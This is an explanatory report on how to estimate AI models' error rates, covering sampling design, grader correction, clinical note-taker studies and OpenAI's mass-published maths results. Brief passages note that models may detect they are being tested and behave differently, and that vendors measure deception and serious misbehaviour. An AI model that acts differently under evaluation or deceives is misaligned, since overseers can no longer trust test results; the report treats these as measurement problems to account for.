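A random sample can give a precise but wrong estimate if it is drawn from an unrepresentative set of conversations. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 20% of tax questions and 4% of everything else. Tax questions make up 5% of a set of donated conversations but 60% of what an accountancy firm asks the assistant. The error rate is then 4.8% in the donated conversations and 13.6% at the firm. A random sample of 2,000 donated conversations would give a confidence interval of roughly 4% to 6%, far below the firm's actual rate. Reweighting the results by topic would help the firm only if the donors' tax questions were about as hard as its own.

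### Sampling different kinds of use separately

If an important kind of use is rare, a simple random sample will contain few examples of it. Auditors deal with this by stratifying, which means dividing the population into groups and drawing a separate sample from each.

Suppose an assistant is wrong on 3% of routine questions, which make up 90% of traffic, and on 15% of the contract questions that make up the other 10%. The buyer draws 200 of each and finds 6 errors among the routine answers and 30 among the contract answers. To estimate the overall rate, the buyer weights each group by its share of traffic:

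(0.9 × 3%) + (0.1 × 15%) = 4.2%

Pooling the two samples without weights gives 36 errors in 400, or 9%, which is more than twice the true rate, because contract questions make up half of the pooled sample but only a tenth of real use. For the same reason, IAASA requires auditors to project errors for each group separately before combining them.

Drawing equal numbers slightly increases the overall estimate's margin of error, to about 2.2 points from 2.0 for a simple random sample of 400. But the simple sample would include only about 40 contract questions, so the margin of error on those would be about 11 points instead of 5. Drawing equal numbers is therefore better for a buyer who mainly wants to know whether the assistant can handle contracts.

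Auditors sometimes give each item a chance of selection proportional to its monetary value. A company could sample an AI model's answers about payments the same way, so that an answer about $50,000 is a hundred times as likely to be chosen as one about $500. The share of wrong answers in the sample then estimates the share of the money that depends on wrong answers, which may matter more to the company than the share of answers that are wrong.

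### Running the same task more than once

A random sample of logs can estimate average accuracy. But logs normally contain only one attempt at each request, so the sample can't show whether the assistant would have given the same answer on another try. Measuring consistency requires running the same tasks again.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's simulation of airline customer service. They left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times. Where a model had a randomness setting, they set it to zero, so the remaining variation came from sources such as the load on the vendor's servers.

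They also tested the models under changed conditions. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and data field names.

All the models, including the newest, were often inconsistent. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was worded differently. A test that uses one wording and one attempt would miss both the inconsistency and the sensitivity to wording. The cost of a task also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA. This variation matters to customers who pay by usage.

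With five runs per task, the consistency measure described earlier is biased upwards. A model with an even chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, although its true score is zero. Turning off randomness may also make models look more consistent than they are in normal use. The researchers used only two benchmarks and ran each with a single set of supporting software. Readers also found a mistake in the consistency calculation as stated in an early version of the paper, first released in February 2026, so figures quoted from that version need checking against the later one.

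Repeated runs add less information about the average error rate than their number suggests. Results from the same task tend to be similar, and a standard formula allows for this:

effective sample size = number of outputs / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of outputs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between errors within a group. If a buyer runs 100 tasks five times each and *ρ* is 0.5, the 500 outputs give about as much information as 167 independent ones. If every task always succeeds or always fails, they give only as much as 100. A buyer who wants to estimate the average error rate would do better to spend the money on new tasks than on repeats. A reasonable compromise is to run most of the sampled tasks once and a random 50 of them five times, some with different wording.

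### Answers from the same conversation

The same formula applies to conversations. An assistant that misreads a contract at the start of a chat may repeat the mistake in every later answer. Suppose a buyer grades all ten answers in each of 40 conversations and *ρ* is 0.2. The 400 answers give about as much information as 143 independent ones. If 12% are wrong, the interval is about 8% to 18%, wider than the 9% to 16% calculated earlier for 400 independent answers. One user who asks the same question every morning has a similar effect.

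The buyer also has to decide whether to draw conversations or answers. Suppose half of all conversations have one answer each, and the model gets 2% of those answers wrong. The other half have nine answers each, and the model gets 10% of those wrong. Drawing conversations at random and grading one random answer from each gives an error rate of 6%. But 90% of all answers are in the longer conversations, so the error rate across all answers is 9.2%. The buyer can correct the 6% figure by weighting each graded answer by the number of answers in its conversation.

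In OpenAI's random sample for GPT-5.6, the new model rewrote only the last reply in each conversation, but OpenAI reports the results per 100,000 conversation turns. Without some weighting, the rate for last replies matches the rate for all replies only if the last replies are typical.

### Whether the tested product is the one people use

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, started a trial in February 2026 that led to a dispute with vendors over which product it had tested. Just before publishing an article about a false or misleading claim, its reporters wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini. They asked again after publication. In the first five months they found 39 major errors. For example, several models accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real one from the Artemis II mission.

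The trial doesn't give an error rate, because Full Fact's account omits how many questions the reporters asked. It lists failures without the successes, the reverse of a vendor's showcase. Each of the 39 entries covers one question before or after publication and can include wrong answers from several models. Counting each model's wrong answer separately gives 67. The questions were also about claims that professional fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, which are probably harder than most of what people ask.

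OpenAI and Google objected to how Full Fact had accessed their models. It had used each company's application programming interface (API), which software developers use to connect to a model. OpenAI replied that this wasn't the usual ChatGPT experience, and that the reporters had supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures and videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the API doesn't represent how most people use AI. It added that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. The social media company X didn't respond to a request for comment about Grok's errors.

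Some of this is fair, since a consumer app may search the web or use a different model by default, and a test that relies on a link the model can't open doesn't measure whether it can recognise a fake picture. But Google's point about old models doesn't explain all the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of Google's latest generation, gave wrong answers in 7 of the 33 entries from before publication.

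Google's retest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Google ran it after Full Fact got in touch. Full Fact had found that models that first gave wrong answers often gave correct ones once its articles were online, sometimes citing those articles. The website may have answered correctly because the answers were easy to find by then. A fairer comparison would put each new question to the API and the website at the same time, before any fact-check appears. A buyer can avoid the need for this comparison by testing the channel its staff will use.

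The product can also change during a test. If an update raises the error rate from 5% to 9% halfway through a month, a sample spread evenly over the month will show about 7%, which is wrong for both versions. The tester should record the date of every output and start again after a known update. Vendors can test the wrong configuration too. OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Nineteen days later, it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had run the questions with the wrong settings.

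OpenAI runs its content tests on the model alone, without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT, such as software that blocks unsafe replies. The results are useful for finding weaknesses in the model, but users of the full product should see fewer violations than the tests produce.

A test can change the behaviour it measures. The PCAOB warns auditors that people may work differently while someone is watching. With AI, a vendor could recognise a well-known tester's account, or the model could detect signs of a test. OpenAI lists models' awareness of being evaluated among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. Testers can reduce the first risk by buying ordinary accounts under names the vendor won't recognise, and the second by using real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, reports that real requests avoid most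 of the cues that reveal a test. A sample of past conversations avoids both problems, because the model answered before anyone chose those conversations for checking.

### Random samples run by the vendor

OpenAI made the GPT-5.6 forecasts described earlier by sampling its own logs. After release, it can repeat the measurement on real traffic to check the forecasts' accuracy. OpenAI's post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether a kind of violation would become more or less common 92% of the time, counting only kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

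Drawing the conversations at random removes the largest problem with a showcase, which is that the company picks flattering examples. It also makes rare problems measurable. OpenAI estimates 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. At that rate, finding ten cases would take more than 100,000 sampled replies on average, far more than an outside tester could read.

There are still reasons for caution, and OpenAI states several of them. In its check on GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for banned content but 1.5 for deception and other misaligned behaviour, and some of the larger errors were too big to be chance. OpenAI had also changed its methods so much since the GPT-5.5 release that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published then. Old conversations are also an imperfect guide because people may ask a new model for different things.

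The comparison between models needs care too. OpenAI found two statistically significant changes in banned content from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without adjusting for the number of categories, so if ten categories hadn't changed, we would still expect about one to look significant.

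Random drawing also leaves the vendor in charge of grading. OpenAI wrote the rules, built the software that labels violations and decided which results to publish. It warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. The PCAOB doesn't let auditors rely only on what a company's staff tell them about whether a control works. An auditor can instead independently repeat a procedure the company has already carried out, which is called reperformance. For OpenAI's forecasts, an auditor could regrade a random selection of the labelled replies, including some the software had passed.

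A vendor's random sample may also not reflect how the buyer will use the product. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees and found about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that employees' use differs from customers' use, so the result isn't a direct measure of safety outside the company.

The most obvious gap is in data on ordinary factual mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI published error rates for GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT traffic. In its documents for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the sections on factual errors use only conversations that users had flagged as wrong. Buyers can learn less from these sections than from the 2025 rates about how often ChatGPT is wrong in normal use, even though OpenAI now has a better-tested method for sampling its traffic.

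### Access for outside auditors

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get evidence from real use, because conversations are private and AI companies usually can't share them. It proposes that they instead apply its forecasting method to public conversation datasets such as WildChat. They could then choose and grade the outputs themselves, but their forecasts would have the larger errors described above.

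Full Fact points out that no independent public-interest body or process systematically checks whether AI services give accurate information, and it is developing its own benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations require a minimum level of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to full use. A buyer could apply such thresholds to its own trial without the vendor's help. Rabanser and colleagues also propose that the industry routinely report and analyse incidents, as aviation does. None of these proposals would give an auditor a random sample of what all the vendor's customers asked.

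The sampling could work like a financial audit. The vendor would fix a numbered list of a month's conversations, and the auditor would check it against billing records, then generate random numbers to select from it. Software would remove names and other identifying details, and the auditor's graders would read the selected conversations on the vendor's computers and publish only the counts. OpenAI already removes identifying details from the flagged conversations in its factual tests, so part of this process exists. Removing those details wouldn't protect privacy perfectly, since people can reveal who they are through what they describe. But the auditor would need to read few conversations. If 299 randomly chosen answers contained no serious errors, the auditor could rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, however many people use the product.

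## Grading the sampled outputs

After an auditor draws 299 answers at random, someone must decide which contain serious errors. A grader who misses most errors will report a low error rate for a bad product, and the random sampling will make that rate look more trustworthy.

### A test of three AI note-takers

AI note-takers for doctors, often called ambient scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, which the doctor checks and signs. In an August 2026 study, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial products. Of these consultations, 57 were recordings of real British doctors with actors, 45 were simulated American ones, and 40 were scripts that the researchers wrote. One product wrote each note in two styles, bringing the total to 565 notes.

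The researchers had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, search every note twelve times. Eleven searches each covered one known kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth covered anything else. The model proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two adversarial reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then compared each candidate error with the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived, some of them duplicates, affected 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

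Some of these errors could harm patients. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

The researchers then measured how much the result depended on their instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, containing 1,295 candidate errors, under a lenient instruction to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

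| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

"Strict" here means reluctant to accept that a candidate error is real, which favours the products. With the same notes, candidate errors and model, the share of notes with an error was 28% under the strict instruction and 97% under the lenient one. The instruction mattered most for judgement calls. For text under the wrong heading, the share of candidates upheld rose from 4% under the strict panel to 89% under the lenient instruction. Comparisons between products also changed. The share of candidates upheld for the worst product was 4.5 times that for the best under the strict panel, but only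 1.2 times under the lenient instruction, and the two worst products swapped places.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. One, an author of the study, judged 20 of 21 upheld errors genuine, and the other, who had no part in the study, judged 12 of 12 genuine. They also judged genuine all 13 of the candidate errors they saw that the panel had rated important but rejected. By an ordinary clinical standard, therefore, 31.3% is probably too low. But clinicians may also tend to accept any reported error they are shown, since these two rejected only one of 46. Including some deliberately false reports would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

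The 31.3% rate also isn't an estimate for real clinics, because the researchers replayed recordings or supplied transcripts instead of sampling live use. The rate ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% across their four sources of consultations, so a different mix would have changed it. Access to patient records, which none of the products had, might have prevented some invented names and dates. Leaving out those two kinds of error lowers the rate to 24.8%. The study had no doctor-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether the products do worse than the doctors they assist.

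The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI products need evaluation. They say they used none of Composo's commercial products for the measurements, and they published their instructions and the reviewers' verdicts. They withheld the notes because of restrictions in the vendors' terms, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't regrade the 565 notes.

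### Vendors' evaluations of their own products

Vendors have the opposite interest. Fox and colleagues review several evaluations that vendors ran themselves. In one, a preprint by Bergman and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of a product's notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2% of the same notes. The vendor published both rates. If it had published only the lower one, buyers could not have known that another reasonable method gave a rate about four times as high.

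*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) comes from Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. The researchers had a language model write notes from 100 transcripts and graded the notes in two ways. A grader that rejected anything not explicitly stated in the transcript gave an average hallucination rate of 35.2%. A grader that accepted reasonable medical inferences gave 9.1%, close to the 10.4% from human annotators.

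Much of that reduction is justified. The literal grader had marked "lisinopril" as invented because the transcript used the drug's brand name, Zestril. But the revised grader also accepted a line about considering a specialist referral, which the doctor in the transcript never mentioned. Vachhani and colleagues defend this as standard care. A doctor might still object to signing a plan they hadn't made, and the vendor isn't the best party to decide whether the line is acceptable.

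A grading standard can also be hidden from buyers. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor that advertised a 90.2% rate for capturing information from consultations. The vendor counted missing information as a defect only if the gap was major or critical, which a buyer couldn't have guessed from the number.

Grading human work by the same standard makes an AI model's error rate easier to interpret. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, evaluated a note-taker made by Suki, where some of them worked. Reviewers marked hallucinations in 31% of its notes and in 20% of notes that doctors had written from the same recordings. The 11-point gap is more informative than the 31% alone, because a standard that a fifth of doctors' notes fail would make almost any product look bad.

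The error rate also depends on whether graders count sentences or whole notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta et al., 2025) reported hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If the errors were independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Once a buyer has settled on a standard, they may use a model to grade the outputs because people would take too long. The model will make some mistakes in applying the standard, which can be measured by its sensitivity (the share of wrong outputs it flags) and its specificity (the share of correct outputs it passes).

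Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, and 1,000 answers of which 100 are wrong. The grader flags 80 of the wrong answers. It also flags 5% of the 900 correct ones, which is 45. It therefore flags 125 answers, or 12.5%, although the true error rate is 10%. In general:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

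true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. If only 1% of answers were wrong, the same grader would flag 5.75% of all answers, nearly six times the true rate. A product with a tenth of the errors would appear to have about half as many. The formula divides by zero when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. In that case the grader is as likely to flag a correct answer as a wrong one, so its flags carry no information.

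*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the model's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller group of outputs that people and the model have both graded. Suppose the model grades 10,000 answers and flags 1,250 as wrong, and an accountant checks a random 400 of the 10,000. The accountant finds 40 wrong answers, 32 of which the model had flagged, and 360 correct answers, 18 of which it had flagged. Sensitivity is therefore 32/40, or 0.8, and specificity is 342/360, or 0.95.

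The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. If the buyer ignored the grader's mistakes, they would report 12.5%, with an interval of about 12% to 13%, which excludes the true rate. The corrected estimate is 10%, with an interval of about 7% to 13%. This interval is wider because the estimates of the grader's error rates come from only 40 wrong answers and 360 correct ones.

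The accountant's 400 verdicts alone would have given an estimate of 10% with about the same precision, so the formula doesn't help here. The buyer can get a more precise estimate by combining the two sets of verdicts directly. The accountant found errors in 32 of the 50 answers the model had flagged (64%) and in 8 of the 350 it had passed (2.3%). Weighting these rates by the shares of all answers that the model flagged and passed gives (0.125 × 64%) + (0.875 × 2.3%) = 10%, with a margin of about 2 points instead of 3.

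The formula is more useful when the calibration set comes from somewhere else, such as an earlier test with a different share of errors. It then assumes that the grader judges the new outputs equally well, which may be false. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration for several models without justifying it. Suppose two products are both wrong 10% of the time, but the grader catches only 60% of the second product's mistakes because they are subtler. It flags 10.5% of the second product's answers. A correction based on the first product turns this into an estimated error rate of 7.3%, so the second product looks better than the first.

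A correction only estimates what the human checkers would have found, so it can't establish whether their standard is the right one. If they work for the vendor or overlook the same errors as the model, the corrected rate will be flawed in the same way.

### Blinding and agreement between graders

Graders may be kinder to a product they like or a company that pays them, so they shouldn't know where an output came from. NEJM Clinician describes a test led by the US Veterans Health Administration in which 11 AI note-takers and three human clinicians wrote notes on each of five simulated visits. Six raters scored every note without knowing who or what had written it. According to Fox and colleagues, the AI notes scored below the human ones in every category.

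Hiding the names may not stop reviewers from working out which outputs are the AI's. In the Suki study, reviewers compared notes from "Model 1" and "Model 2", and Model 1 appears to have been the AI throughout. The AI's notes were also noticeably wordier. A reviewer who guessed right on one pair could have recognised the AI in all the others. Shuffling the labels for each pair would have made this harder.

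Graders can't always be blinded. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors assessed AI drafts of their own notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of the drafts. The doctors knew what had happened in the consultation, which an outside grader might not, but they also knew an AI had written the drafts.

Agreement between graders shows whether they understand the standard in the same way. The raw percentage can mislead, because two graders who each reject nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Fox and colleagues' two model reviewers agreed on 86.2% of candidate errors. Given how often each rejected a candidate, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

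kappa = (0.862 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is moderate. Agreement among clinicians can be lower. In another study by Bergman and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a similar scale. When experts agree this little, there is no reliable set of right answers for measuring a model grader's sensitivity and specificity. Few AI products have outputs that a computer can check as conclusively as it can check a formal proof.

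The choice of statistic can also hide disagreement. Palm and colleagues reported agreement of 0.94 on whether a note contained a hallucination, using a measure that doesn't adjust for how often reviewers gave each answer. Suki's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* reports that when the company later tested a similar questionnaire on 84 pairs of notes, its raters couldn't agree on what counted as a hallucination. The second result doesn't refute the first, because the notes and AI models were different, but it is a good reason not to rely on the 0.94 figure.

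### Severity

Counting errors does not measure their severity, since a misspelt street name and an invented allergy each count as one error, although only the allergy could kill someone. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025) examined AI summaries of 100 randomly chosen emergency visits. Only 33% of the summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, had no errors. But the errors' average potential for harm was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more.

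One response is to give serious errors more weight, but the choice of weights can determine which product scores better. Suppose product A makes ten minor errors in 100 notes, and product B makes two minor errors and two critical ones. If a critical error counts as three minor ones, B does better, with 8 points to A's 10. If it counts as ten, A does better, with 10 points to B's 22. Vendors should therefore publish the number of errors at each severity level, so that buyers can apply their own weights.

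The levels need written definitions. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues had two leading AI models grade the importance of details from consultations. The models barely agreed without written definitions (kappa = 0.18). Kappa was 0.66 when definitions were provided, although part of the improvement may have come from using a different pair of models and different details.

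### Omissions

Model graders are particularly poor at detecting omissions. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues made flawed copies of accurate notes by removing, adding or altering a fact. They then tested how often a model grader scored the flawed copy lower than the original. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight grader setups, the success rate was 79% to 94% for additions and alterations but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

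Rewording the instructions or taking a majority vote over several runs didn't solve the problem. Results improved when the grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. If 20% of notes had an omission, it would flag only about 7% of all notes. The correction formula could recover the 20%, but an error of one percentage point in the false alarm rate would shift the result by nearly four points.

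*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a panel of models can replicate experts' judgement on whether a summary contains particular facts. This is consistent with the companion paper, because looking for a named fact is much easier than noticing that something is missing.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that people also find omissions harder to spot than false statements. Yet Fox and colleagues cite three audits with human reviewers in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In their own study, where models did the reviewing under a strict instruction, the share was 23%. If nobody has tested a model grader on omissions, the error rate it produces may therefore leave out the most common kind of error.

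### Comparing a demonstration with a published rate

Journalists hunting for mistakes in a launch video will probably apply very different standards from a vendor's model grading ordinary traffic. To compare demonstrated outputs fairly with randomly sampled ones, the tester should mix them together, remove anything that reveals which is which, and give them all to the same graders.

Even then, false alarms can hide the vendor's selection. Suppose 1% of the demonstrated answers and 10% of the sampled ones are wrong, which implies a selection ratio of 11. The grader from the earlier example would flag 5.75% of the demonstrated answers and 12.5% of the sampled ones, so the ratio would appear to be only 2.3. The tester should correct both rates before comparing them.

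An outsider who wants to compare a demonstration with an error rate that someone else has published needs that publication to state:

1. The full grading instructions, including how graders treated minor errors, reasonable inferences and claims they couldn't check.
2. The unit counted, and which kinds of error the graders looked for. If nobody looked for omissions, the omission rate is unknown, not zero.
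3. Who the graders were, who paid them, what they knew about the source of each output, and how often they agreed beyond chance.
4. Whether the rate is raw or corrected, with the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the size of the human-checked set, and whether that set came from the same product.
5. Whether the confidence interval covers only the luck of the sample or also the uncertainty about the grader.
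6. The number of errors at each level of severity, with the definitions of the levels.

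## Mathematics: OpenAI's published results and randomly drawn conjectures

Mathematics ought to be a good subject for estimating how often an AI model is wrong, because a computer can check a formal proof more conclusively than any panel of graders can. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. It also disclosed roughly how many problems the model had attempted, which vendors rarely do, but outsiders still can't calculate the model's error rate.

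### The October release and its corrections

OpenAI had previously published mathematical results in small batches, such as August's "selection of ten results" in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. A family can include a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

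The results were at different stages of checking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to the release's papers on computer science, combinatorics and related subjects, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

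On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a single sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October, fourteen other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

### What the percentages measure

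These figures give three percentages that people could easily mistake for a success rate or an error rate.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 372 / 4,000 | 9% | Published families per problem attempted |
| 3 / 722 | 0.4% | Manuscripts withdrawn within a day |
| 17 / 722 | 2.4% | Manuscripts withdrawn or repaired within four days |

The 9% is the closest figure to a success rate, but it depends on what counts as a success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Counting only full solutions leaves about 234, or 6% of the attempts. The percentage also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and its announcement doesn't explain the choice. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but an easier list of problems could account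 for the whole difference.

The 0.4% and 2.4% rates count only errors that someone had found and OpenAI had acknowledged, and four days isn't long to read 722 manuscripts, one of them 199 pages long. The denominator also includes manuscripts with complete Lean proofs, where Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. If the share of manuscripts with such proofs is 42%, the same as for families, about 420 manuscripts have none. Among those, the rates would be 0.7% for withdrawals and up to 4% for withdrawals and repairs combined.

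The three withdrawals share one cause, so they are also weaker evidence than three separate mistakes would be. Other errors could spread through the release in the same way. For example, one manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the release, which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed.

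None of the three percentages is the model's error rate, because OpenAI hasn't published what happened to the other 3,600 or so problems. The model may have admitted defeat on nearly all of them. Or it may have written many wrong proofs that OpenAI's checks caught before publication. Suppose it gave up on 3,000 problems and produced wrong proofs for the other 600. More than 60% of its finished proofs would then have been wrong, and the release would look exactly the same. Without assumptions about the missing attempts, the share that ended in a wrong proof could be anything from almost zero to about 91%. (Some of the missing attempts may also have produced correct proofs that OpenAI held back, or that turned out to be in the literature already.)

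A count of the problems the model gave up on would remove much of this uncertainty. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, but these describe successes.

### What carries over to products

OpenAI had not released the model behind the October results, so outsiders couldn't rerun the problems to see how often it succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the independent advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, saying it needed such evaluations to develop tools for mathematics and other sciences.

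A ChatGPT customer uses a different model, usually asks much easier questions, and receives answers that nobody at OpenAI has filtered. The lack of filtering raises the customer's error rate, other things being equal, while the easier questions lower it. The release therefore can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's error rate, or even to set a lower limit on it. It does show that a model can make a simple mistake in an advanced argument and that OpenAI may publish the mistake. A customer who needs a correct proof should have it checked, possibly with Lean.

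The three-hour average may not describe every result either. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI says that its best-known result, about the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, which they take to mean that it needed far more computing. A customer with the same model might not be able to reproduce that result at an ordinary price.

### What a Lean proof settles

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, and they can miss a small error, such as a wrong sign, in a long proof. Lean reduces the proof to steps that a small, trusted program can check. If the program accepts every step, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. Outsiders can repeat the check on their own computers. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects to analyse how the proofs were built.

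Someone must still check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who left out "greater than 2" when writing it in Lean would have a false statement, because 2 isn't the sum of two primes. Lean would accept a one-line disproof of that statement, but this wouldn't settle Goldbach's conjecture.

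Such slips are common even among specialists. Over ten months, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote the main results of 50 papers in Lean by hand, as statements without proofs. People reviewed each statement in depth. The team then had AI models audit the statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 (22%). In another seven cases, the published paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

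The team corrected all 11 mistakes before release and has found no more since. FormalConjectures, a larger collection, had 3,604 formal statements and 511 merged fixes by October 2026. That is about one fix for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed more than one.

If OpenAI's statements had the same error rate as the Browning team's had before the AI audit, about 34 of the roughly 156 formalized families would contain a mistake. This figure is only a rough guide, because OpenAI may have checked its statements better or worse, and Browning and colleagues had mostly chosen papers whose statements were easy to formalize. Leech and colleagues report that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

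Checking the statement of a theorem is usually far less work than checking its proof. For example, OpenAI's manuscript on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, proves that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof takes 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues found that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. An expert can compare those lines with the original claim in a few minutes.

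The same conclusion follows from the Riemann hypothesis, which puts all the zeros in question at real part 1/2. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof in Lean.

Other statements need more interpretation. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu notes a dispute over whether the formal statement captured the informal one. People who know the original problem have to resolve such a dispute, because more lines of proof can't.

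If a manuscript has a Lean proof, an auditor should confirm that the proof adds no extra assumptions, which software can do, and then compare the statement it proves with the original problem. Without a Lean proof, someone has to check the whole argument.

### Mistakes in eleven preprints

In November, Liu, a Stanford mathematician, repeated the totals of three withdrawals and fourteen revisions and reported further mistakes. Liu's team has developed OSVerify, an open-source tool in which one AI agent looks for possible errors in a proof and another judges whether they are real. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, which Liu cites as part of the October release and which cover subjects including distances between points in the plane. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the preprints' main conclusions survived revision.

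Some of the eleven may be among the fourteen manuscripts that OpenAI had already revised, but none can be among the three withdrawn ones, whose arguments failed. Between 17 and 28 manuscripts, or 2.4% to 3.9% of the release, therefore have known problems.

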